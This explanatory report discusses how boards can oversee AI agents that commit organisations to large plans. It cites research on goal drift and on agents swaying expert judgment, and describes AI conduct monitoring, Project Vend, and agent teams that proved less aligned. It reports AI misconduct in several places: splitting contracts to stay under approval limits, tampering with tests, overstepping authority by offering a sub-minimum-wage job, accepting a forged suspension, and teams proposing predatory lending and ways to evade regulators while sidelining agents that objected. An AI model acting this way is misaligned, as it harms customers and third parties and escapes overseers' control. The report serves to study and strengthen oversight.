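Review gates apply only to work that someone has recognised as a programme, but an agent can also commit an organisation through ordinary purchases, each within the agent's delegated limit. Suppose the manufacturer's agent needs approval for any contract above $250,000. It could sign 40 contracts of $200,000 with one supplier, for conveyors, scanners, software and maintenance, and commit $8 million without needing approval for any of them.

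The agent need not be trying to evade the limit. After the first few purchases, the same supplier's equipment is the best choice because it works with what the warehouse already has. By the fortieth contract, the staff know only this supplier's system, and the company's data is in its format, so the company has adopted a technology that its board never discussed.

**Cumulative limits** catch this earlier if the payment software adds up commitments in several ways:

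- **By supplier.** With a limit of $1 million in any 12 months, the sixth contract would need approval. The software should treat companies with the same owner as one supplier.
- **By programme.** This catches an agent that spreads the same $8 million across ten suppliers.
- **By duration.** A contract that runs beyond the current approval, or a series of renewals that adds up to more than a year, goes to a person even if the sum is small.

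The software should count everything the company has promised to pay, including minimum orders and cancellation charges, because the amount paid so far may be only a small part of the total. The 12-month period should also roll forward continuously. If the total resets every January, an agent could sign five contracts in December and five more a few weeks later without any review.

Even an accurate total of payments can hide a cheap commitment that is expensive to reverse, so the organisation should also keep a running estimate of the reversal cost. For example, the programme might have spent $3 million by month seven and still be reversible for $500,000. Moving the customer records to the supplier's format in month eight might cost only $50,000 but raise the reversal cost to $4 million. Humans should review the plan before that step, even though it is one of the cheapest.

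Reversal cost also depends on how the steps of the plan depend on one another. Tewari derives a formula for how many steps someone has to recheck, on average, when one step chosen at random fails:

1 + R / n

Here *n* is the number of steps and *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends, directly or indirectly, on the other. If a plan has 12 steps and each depends on the one before, there are 66 pairs and the average is 6.5 steps. If the same 12 steps form three independent chains of four, there are 18 pairs and the average is 2.5. A board can reasonably ask the agent for a plan with independent chains, perhaps using three sites that don't rely on one another, and accept a somewhat higher price for it.

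### How a plan drifts from its goal

Researchers use "goal drift" for an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. It is easy to confuse with sensible adaptation, such as changing a plan that no longer works because a supplier went bankrupt in month seven. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that an agent's freedom to adapt its subgoals makes the two harder to tell apart.

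*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested drift in a simulated investment firm, where each step represented a quarter of a year. In one setting, the agent was told to pursue profit first and then switch back to its real goal, which was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it held. All four models drifted to some extent, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal. The models drifted more by failing to sell their old holdings than by buying the wrong new ones. Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier trading with meaningless text of the same length, so the length of the record was not the main cause. The models seem to have been repeating the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

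Newer models do better under the same pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 simulated quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. But when the newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after that model had drifted from its goal, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably in all the trading tests. Some others invested new money correctly but kept the old, unsuitable shares. The problem was much smaller in a second simulation, which involved prioritizing emergency room patients, so it probably depends a good deal on the task.

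An 18-month plan may well pass through several models, and each new one will inherit the previous model's record. Reviewers who look only at recent decisions could find them all sensible while the company keeps paying for a contract that no longer serves the goal. At each review gate, someone should go through the old commitments and ask whether the company would make them today.

The most recent evidence suggests that strong agents rarely lose track of their goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built video games from scratch in runs that averaged about 1,000 model calls. A language model reviewed samples of the work and judged that 96% to 100% of the sampled actions still served the goal. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol kept to its original plan in only 91.4% of actions during the last quarter of the run, but nearly all of the rest still served the goal,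 typically because the plan had gained approved additions. Bai and colleagues conclude that a long run should be judged against its current goal rather than its first plan. However, these runs lasted only hours, with no change in the market or management partway through. Staying on task also didn't guarantee a good result. Kimi K3 stayed on task almost as consistently as the OpenAI models, but human players preferred its games far less often.

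The current goal is a good standard only if the agent hasn't rewritten it without telling anyone. *Argus* (2026), which describes a system for running long tasks, warns that a legitimate change of objective looks the same from outside as a failure, and that an objective can shrink to whatever the agent can finish. For example, "Cut the cost per order by 15%" might become "install the robots by March". *Argus* adds that the evidence for a change may be lost when software shortens a long record, and that the component doing the work has the strongest incentive to accept the change. The organisation can address both problems fairly simply by keeping the approved goal in a file that the agent can read but not edit, and by requiring a person to sign every revision.

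*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) offers some support for keeping an external record. In its experiment, removing only the store of an agent's commitments made the agent abandon its own plan at almost every step. But the agent never completed its tasks even with the store, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much such a record would help a capable agent.

#### Agents that persist too long

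An agent can also fail by keeping to a plan that has stopped working. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a research question along with a record of ten searches that had led nowhere. Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive approach than after an equally long record of neutral searches. Seven of them switched less often by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, while the eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in only 23.5% of cases, down from 87%. Describing the record as somebody else's work rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference. Replacing the agent may therefore achieve little if its successor receives the same log.

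Other experiments find no such tendency. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested several ways to make gpt-oss-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, continue with something because of what it had already spent, and none worked. The results may differ because one experiment posed a written dilemma and the other gave agents earlier work to continue. A model could give the textbook answer that past spending should be ignored and still continue the work when acting as an agent.

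Agents also seem more likely to stick with a failing plan when they decide together as equals. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) asked OpenAI's o4-mini to divide $20 million between two divisions of a company. When the division it had funded earlier was doing badly, the model gave that division only $4.65 million on average. But when two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they backed the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. The experiment tested only one model, which is now old, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two agents as proof that a plan should continue.

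Reviewers can check any long plan with little effort by giving a fresh copy of the agent the current facts and the approved goal, without the history, and asking how it would spend the remaining money. If its answer is very different from the existing plan, they should find out why.

### What reviewers need at each gate

A reviewer who sees only the agent's latest report will tend to judge whether the next stage sounds sensible. To judge whether the programme is still worth its cost, the reviewer needs information from the past as well. The manufacturer's board might receive the following at the end of the pilot:

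| Information | In the warehouse programme |
|---|---|
| The original forecast, as approved | 500 orders an hour at $2.10 each |
| What has happened | 430 orders an hour at $2.40 each |
| What changed in the plan, and who agreed | One site instead of two; the operations manager, in month three |
| The rejected options, at today's prices | A second shift would cost $1 million less than the agent estimated |
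| The cost of stopping | $0.6 million now, $4 million after the next contract |

Someone other than the agent should store the original forecast, because an agent that can overwrite it can make the programme appear to be on target. The rejected options need fresh prices because the choice in month six is between continuing and the best alternative available then. The board can use the two figures for stopping to see what it would lose by delaying the decision until the next gate.

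The list of changes helps the board decide whether to repair the plan or replace it. Tewari's theory assigns a cost to each step that a revision changes, because overseers have approved those steps and other people rely on them. Suppose a repaired plan is worth $300,000 less than a new one but changes two steps instead of ten. The company should keep the repaired plan if each of the eight extra changes would cost other people more than $37,500. Repairs also accumulate into what Tewari calls "patch debt", and Tewari shows that at some point a company does better to rebuild the plan than to patch it again. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, has checked the theory only on simulated cases, so boards should use its reasoning but not rely on it for an exact threshold.

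### Escalation of commitment

Good information helps only if reviewers are willing to act on it. One obstacle is escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in a failing course despite clear signs that stopping would be better. In a 1976 experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, people invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

Continuing with a disappointing project is not always a mistake, though. Before the pilot, the warehouse programme is worth starting only if its chance of success is above 56%. After the pilot, the first $3 million has gone whatever the board decides. If *q* is the new estimate of the chance of success, the board should continue when

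20q + 2(1 − q) > 9

which means when *q* is above 39%. If the pilot lowers the estimate from 60% to 45%, the company should finish a programme that it would be wrong to start.

This reasoning is correct, but it can justify an endless series of overruns. The agent might report at the first gate that finishing the job will take $9 million, then give the same figure six months and $5 million later. Each decision to continue may look right on its own. The board has to compare the two forecasts to see that the agent's cost forecasts are unreliable.

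Research on managers gives some guidance about who should make the decision. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people escalated their commitment most when they had set the goal themselves, less when someone had assigned it to them, and least when they had inherited it. The executive who championed the robots should therefore present evidence at the gate but not have the deciding vote. A board member who joined after the approval would be a better choice, if they have time to learn about the programme.

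Nickel and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 302 participants in total, to see how past mistakes affect later decisions. Managers who had abandoned a promising project expected to regret stopping another, which made some of them, mainly those who focus on possible gains, more likely to continue with a failing project. Those who had persisted too long with a project expected to regret doing so again, which made some of them quicker to stop. A board that has just watched a competitor succeed with an idea it rejected may therefore be too lenient with an agent's plan at the next gate.

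Boards can reduce the pressure to continue a project by making it easier to stop. A manager who loses the whole budget when a project ends has a strong reason to defend it, so the company might let the department keep part of the unspent money for its next proposal. The board can also agree before the pilot that the programme will end if it misses the written target, unless a majority votes to renew it. A director who wants to continue would then have to justify spending another $9 million, and nobody would have to propose cancelling the programme.

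## Do human approvers exercise their own judgment?

A review gate is useful only if the reviewers form their own view of the plan. Recent experiments give good reason to doubt that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, which is the usual assumption according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). However, none of these experiments follows a board through an 18-month commitment, and most last an hour or less.

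### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin toss

The most direct test is a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They recruited 50 professionals experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Participants had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend rolling it out or discontinuing it.

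The analysts had to make four choices along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- compare the farms' results after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much each group had changed over time
- cover every farm in the cooperative, or only those enrolled in the programme
- give more weight to farms that produce more, or count every farm equally

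KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which analysts worked with AI agents on choices between two defensible options. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss decided which option the analyst's agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts about this. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The experiment compared analysts whose agents favoured opposite options. Because these preferences were assigned at random, a large and consistent difference between the groups had to come from the agents.

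On the four analytical choices, the analysts picked their agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agents had had no influence. The 86% somewhat overstates that influence, because some analysts would have picked the same option anyway. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, the coin toss determined about 72% of the choices, and in another 14% the analyst happened to agree with the agent.

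The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54% of analysts favoured a full roll-out when the agent did, compared with 36% when it leaned the other way. By the main statistical test, chance alone would produce an effect this large about 7% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

The recommendation depended on an estimate, which in turn depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the roll-out-or-discontinue recommendations just from which way the agents leaned on those choices, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common answer. The same could happen with the warehouse robots. Before the board sees a figure, someone has decided whether to count returned orders, which year to compare against and how much weight to give December.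 Even if the directors consider the figure carefully, those choices could largely settle their conclusion.

The analysts weren't very aware of this. They remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% of those who answered the closing questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Those who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the rest. An approver's confidence and a well-written justification are therefore poor evidence of independent judgment. This is one reason to test reviewers with deliberately flawed proposals instead of asking them how carefully they read.

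#### What the 86% leaves open

Neither option in this experiment was wrong, so following the agent was not a mistake. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that accepting a sound, convincing argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence. Some of the analysts may have weighed the argument and found it good, but the trial can't separate them from those who just went along. It also had no group advised by a human colleague, so it doesn't show that people defer more to AI than to a confident co-worker.

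Herdağdelen and colleagues also made the agents' leans stronger than usual to measure their effect, so ordinary agents may have less influence. The trial covered one task, one profession and one model, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The cooperative was fictional, so no analyst would have to answer for a bad recommendation two years later.

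Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who had one, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. These figures don't measure how much the agent helped, because the 11 picked their own group and were less experienced on average. Still, an organisation that takes the agent away to protect its staff's judgment may get worse analysis.

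### Executives, consultants and shopkeepers

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then discussed their forecasts with one another, half consulted ChatGPT, and everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were worse than their old ones. Those who talked with one another tended to become more cautious.

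Everyone was forecasting Nvidia's share price, so a rally would have made the optimists look like good forecasters. The rise in confidence is the more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on how the shares later performed.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheets suggested one answer, but details in the interview notes changed it. About 84% of the consultants working without AI got the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those using GPT-4. But graders rated the AI users' written advice more highly, even when it recommended the wrong brand. Today's models would probably solve that case, but the experiment shows that AI can make a proposal better written and its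 recommendation worse, which will mislead a director who judges the proposal by its polish.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp. It had no clear average effect on business performance. Owners who had already been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Most likely, the stronger owners were better at choosing which problems to ask about and which suggestions to act on. If so, the approver's own ability matters more when everyone has an affordable AI adviser.

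### How judgment weakens

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. TecnoAndroid describes research by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi, released in July 2026, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. People who saw deliberately wrong hints from an AI said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped. This is evidence against the idea that high stakes will make directors careful, although the experiment's penalties were tiny compared with losing $20 million.

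**Anchoring** is the tendency to be swayed by the first number or answer one sees, and it can affect even people who distrust the source. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued a house after researchers had altered its listing price. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the false price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it and attributed their valuations to the neighbourhood, the property's features and their own judgment. A board that reads "$20 million" in an AI agent's proposal is in much the same position, even if it then spends a month negotiating.

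**Approval fatigue** occurs when people get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people overseeing agents then rely on shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers also assume that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they usually work.

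**Loss of skill** is slower. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths. Doctors working without the AI found a growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics, such as a heavier workload, may account for part of the drop.

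Research on pilots suggests which skills are most at risk. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched the automation off. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. A board in month eight of a warehouse programme needs skills closer to these than to manual control.

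### From many small approvals to a few large ones

The evidence on approval fatigue comes mainly from programmers, who may approve an agent's actions dozens of times a day. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's data from Claude Code. Users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions when they were new to it, and in more than 40% once they were experienced. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention. Many had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, which can be sensible when a mistake shows up within minutes and one command can undo it.

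The length of plans can overwhelm reviewers, as can the number of approvals. A board that approves only four plans a year may receive several hundred pages of analysis with each one, which the agent produced in an afternoon. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic estimates that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this volume pushes reviewers towards either rubber-stamping or handing the review to more agents, and they expect flaws to be harder to catch in high-level decisions than in narrow tasks.

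Fatigue among staff can also affect the directors' decisions. Before the warehouse proposal gets to the board, a finance analyst may have accepted two hundred of the agent's small choices about dates, categories and missing data. If the analyst was accepting them without checking by the end of the week, the board would have no way of knowing.

Automation bias and anchoring probably carry over to large decisions more directly, since both appear when people make a single judgment. A programmer who trusts an agent too much finds out when the program crashes, but a board may approve seven more plans before the first one fails. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia warns that when AI works reliably for months, employees get used to checks that rarely change anything.

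Large decisions have some advantages over small approvals, because directors have weeks to consider them, can order their own analysis, and may have to defend the result in public. These advantages help only if directors use them. An expensive 18-month programme that gets 20 minutes at the end of a long meeting is reviewed no more carefully than a small approval.

### When overruling the agent makes things worse

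A board that relies on its own judgment may reject good plans. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination outperformed both when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, as approval does.

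The AI systems in those experiments were far weaker than today's, and the problem grows as AI improves, because people lose more by overruling a stronger system. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% of those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

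The physicians largely ignored good advice, while Anthropic's analysts were swayed by arbitrary advice. One plausible reason is that the physicians made the diagnosis themselves and consulted the model as a reference, whereas the analysts used an agent that ran the whole analysis and gave an opinion at every step. A board that receives a finished plan is in a position much more like the analysts'.

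Human overrides have a poor record in several kinds of routine decision. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who more often hired against a job test's recommendation ended up with employees who left sooner. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events.

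That last finding explains when an override is worth having. Here is an invented example, in which a director and an agent each judge whether proposals will succeed:

| Proposals | Share of total | Agent is right | Director is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director knows something important that the agent doesn't | 20% | 60% | 95% |
| All others | 80% | 85% | 64% |
| Overall | 100% | 80% | 70% |

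The share of correct judgments is 70% if the director always decides, 80% if the agent always decides, and 87% if the director overrules the agent only in the first row. Although the director is less accurate overall, they can add those seven points, but only by accepting the agent's judgment on the other 80% of proposals.

Companies' sales forecasts show a similar pattern. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 software-generated forecasts that staff at four companies could adjust. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, probably because staff made them for a definite reason, such as a coming sales promotion. Small adjustments often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests wishful thinking.

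The case for letting the agent's decisions stand is therefore strongest when decisions are frequent and produce quick results, so the organisation can compare how often the agent and the approver were right. It is weak for strategic decisions, because no one has shown that agents make them better than managers do, and the approver is more likely to know something that isn't in the files, such as a director's private talks about selling the site. Some disagreements are also about the company's purpose rather than about accuracy. For example, a board might reject the plan that would save the most money because it would close a site in a town that depends on it.

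A sensible rule is to let approvers overrule the agent whenever they like, provided they write down the fact or goal that the plan gets wrong. If they say only that they aren't comfortable with a plan, that should start an inquiry, but it is a poor reason to drop the plan.

### Remedies for rubber-stamping

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest several remedies, including asking for the expert's opinion before the agent gives its own and presenting the case for both options. Their trial didn't test these remedies, and hardly any of the evidence from elsewhere involves strategic decisions made with agents.

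#### Recording a view first

If directors write down their own view before they see the agent's, its proposal can't anchor that view, but the Anthropic trial suggests they may still abandon it. Analysts who had already taken a side when the agent presented its arguments switched 60% of the time if it disagreed with them, compared with 6% if it agreed. However, these analysts had volunteered an opinion during the work, and nobody had asked them to think it through and write down their reasons.

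*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the remedy on 199 people, along with two other methods of making people pause before taking an AI's advice. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an organisation that chooses approval software based on what users like will probably choose a less effective design.

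A written view also makes deference visible. If the directors favoured a second shift in their March notes but robots in the April minutes, someone can ask what changed their minds. The reason may be innocent, since Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) found in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* that scientists' ratings of the same research idea change over time. One director changing sides means little, but if all nine move to the agent's position every time, the board is probably not exercising much judgment.

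#### Asking for real options

*Number of Alternatives and Efficiency in Different Types of Top-Management Decisions* (Gemünden and Hauschildt, 1985) examines 83 decisions by the leaders of a German technology company. The leaders later rated their decisions as very good about six times as often when they had considered more than one alternative as when they had only accepted or rejected a single proposal. The true effect is probably smaller, because the leaders were grading their own decisions and easier problems may have offered more alternatives.

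An agent's options give the board a real choice only if they differ in something that matters. Three versions of the robot plan at different prices are still one idea. The directors should also ask about the choices inside the analysis. Turner wants to be able to explain why each choice suits the question, and how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. Four choices with two options each, as in the farm study, give 2⁴ = 16 possible analyses, which an agent could run in an afternoon. If robots come out ahead in 15 of the 16, the choices hardly matter. If it's only nine, the evidence is inconclusive, and the board should decide which assumptions it believes.

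#### Arguing against the plan

A board can also assign someone to make the case against the proposal. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave groups of MBA students a business case. Groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with the outcome.

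A devil's advocate is less effective when everyone knows the role is an act. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a person who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking than one who had been told to disagree. The manufacturer should therefore look for someone who already doubts the robots, perhaps the manager who would run the second shift, and give that person the data and two weeks to prepare. The board should bear in mind that the manager has an interest in the outcome, but so does whoever has championed the robots.

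#### Allowing enough time

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that extra time could help people move away from an AI's wrong prediction. The tasks took seconds, so this is weak evidence for giving directors three weeks instead of one. A better reason is that checking a supplier's references or visiting a warehouse that already uses the robots takes days.

#### Keeping people practised

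Anthropic found in its Claude Code data that experts in the field they were working on succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, and that expertise in the field mattered more than programming skill. Expertise doesn't prevent deference, as the 50 analysts showed, but an approver without it can do little more than check that the document looks complete.

The organisation therefore needs some planning work that people still do themselves. The manufacturer could have its managers prepare one department's budget each year without the agent, then compare it line by line with the agent's version. The department should be small, because the managers' budget may well be worse. The managers would also learn how many assumptions go into a budget, and which ones they would want to check when the agent next presents a finished plan.

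## Can AI systems share the reviewing?

Directors who want to judge an agent's plan for themselves can rarely read everything behind it, but they could have other AI systems read it first. AI developers already do this on a huge scale, though mostly for a different purpose.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that the company screens every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. AI monitors also flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50 of them. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalates between one and ten of every 100,000 internal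 coding sessions for review.

If reading a transcript takes ten minutes, Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time reviewers just to read the transcripts that the monitors flag. The monitors flag only one or two in every thousand, so reading every transcript would take at least 200,000 people. People already struggle to keep up with the agents' finished work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at the company.

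The value of those 50 readings depends almost entirely on the AI systems that select the transcripts. If ten of the 100,000 flagged transcripts were serious, a random sample of 50 would include one of them about once every four years. Yet Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review steps.

These figures are about monitoring conduct, which is different from judging whether a strategy is good. A conduct monitor checks for things an agent should not do, such as tampering with a test, and a person can often settle the matter the same day. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. A warehouse plan that overestimates December demand would pass such a monitor, because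 the agent did nothing improper in writing it. The figures show why organisations turn to AI reviewers, but they don't show that an AI reviewer can recognise a bad plan.

### A shopkeeper with an AI boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one AI agent supervising another's business decisions at a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase of the experiment, a Claude agent called Claudius ran the shop alone and lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling at a loss. In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval.

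Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on a customer but granted about eight times as many. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount might have cost only part of it. Someone who tracked only discounts would have thought the shop had become stricter.

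The shop started to make money, and weekly losses became rare. But Anthropic had also made other changes, including to the model, the instructions and the tools. For instance, Claudius could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before placing an order. Cash, the chief executive, and Claudius sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting from sales to "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash.

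Anthropic attributes this to the two agents sharing a model and therefore many of the same blind spots. It suspects that training models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Cash was poorly suited to correct Claudius's generosity because it had the same tendency.

A fixed procedure helped more than the supervisor did. Claudius had been immediately offering low prices and optimistic delivery dates for new products. It was then required to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. The procedure worked without anyone judging whether Claudius was being too generous. A third agent, which made custom T-shirts and other merchandise, was also more useful than the chief executive. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear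 separation between that agent's job and Claudius's.

#### The onion contract

An engineer at Anthropic asked the AI agent Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. A second agent, Cash, called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The engineer would buy the onions in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another staff member told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the deal.

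In another case, Claudius heard that people were stealing from the shop and offered an employee $10 an hour to act as its security officer. The pay was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Again, it was a person who objected.

Information about both laws may well have been available to the model, since the onion ban is popular trivia and minimum wages are easy to look up. But Cash researched suppliers and prices, and neither agent seems to have checked whether the contract was legal. Adding a second agent achieved little because it considered the same question as the first. A compulsory legal check could have caught the problem, even if the same model had done it.

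#### A trial in a newsroom

The Wall Street Journal tested the shop in its own newsroom in late 2025. Its columnist Joanna Stern writes, in an article that To Vima carried, that Cash ended a period of free goods and Claudius went back to refusing price cuts. Then a reporter produced forged documents in which a board suspended Cash's authority. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the suspension after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

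Newer models would probably be harder to fool, and the model in the trial had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic sells. Andon Labs and Anthropic also suspect that Claudius had too much conversation to keep track of. But Cash learned of its supposed suspension from the agent it was supervising and had no separate way to check, a weakness that a better model would only partly fix.

### Do larger teams correct themselves?

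*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with different jobs to single agents running the same model. The teams did better on business goals but were less "aligned", meaning that they kept less closely to the principles the developer had trained the model to follow. This happened even though such a team might be expected to catch mistakes that a pair would miss.

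The comparison used twelve scenarios in which profit conflicted with avoiding harm. In ten of them, the agents acted as a consultancy writing a proposal for a client, and each scenario was based on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency. The other two were software projects. One was a system for recommending news articles, where false stories attracted more views. The other was a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

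The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns worked by email, while the software team had a project manager and programmers who approved one another's code. The single agent received the same task, and in the consultancy scenarios it was also told to simulate a discussion among the team's roles. A language model graded each consultancy proposal for business value and adherence to principles from Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. For the software projects, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs and measured the results.

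In one scenario, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending, and it proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and minimising scrutiny from regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

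Refusals explain a small part of the single agent's lead in ethics, because single agents refuse to write the proposal more often and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. On the original scale of 1 to 7, the lead was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. People who graded 74 of the proposals, without being told what produced each one, found the same gap, although their scores agreed only moderately with the AI grader's (a correlation of 0.57).

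Shen and colleagues trace the gap to how the teams divided and shared their work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did those jobs without considering the client's problem as a whole. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or excluded those agents from later conversations. A director who read only the finished proposal would not learn that part of the team had objected.

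The programmers' approvals did not prevent the problem either. Each approver looked at a piece of the code, and no agent tracked whether the whole system met its ethical goal. Shen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with simple review steps and report that these did not solve it.

The scenarios were designed to set profit against ethics, so they don't show how often a team would go wrong on ordinary work. The gap also depended heavily on the model. It was much smaller in the consultancy tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, and today's models are newer still. An organisation should therefore test its planning agents in the team they will work in. It should also let any agent send objections straight to a human approver, so that the agent writing the proposal doesn't decide which ones reach the board.

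### Choosing between two plausible plans

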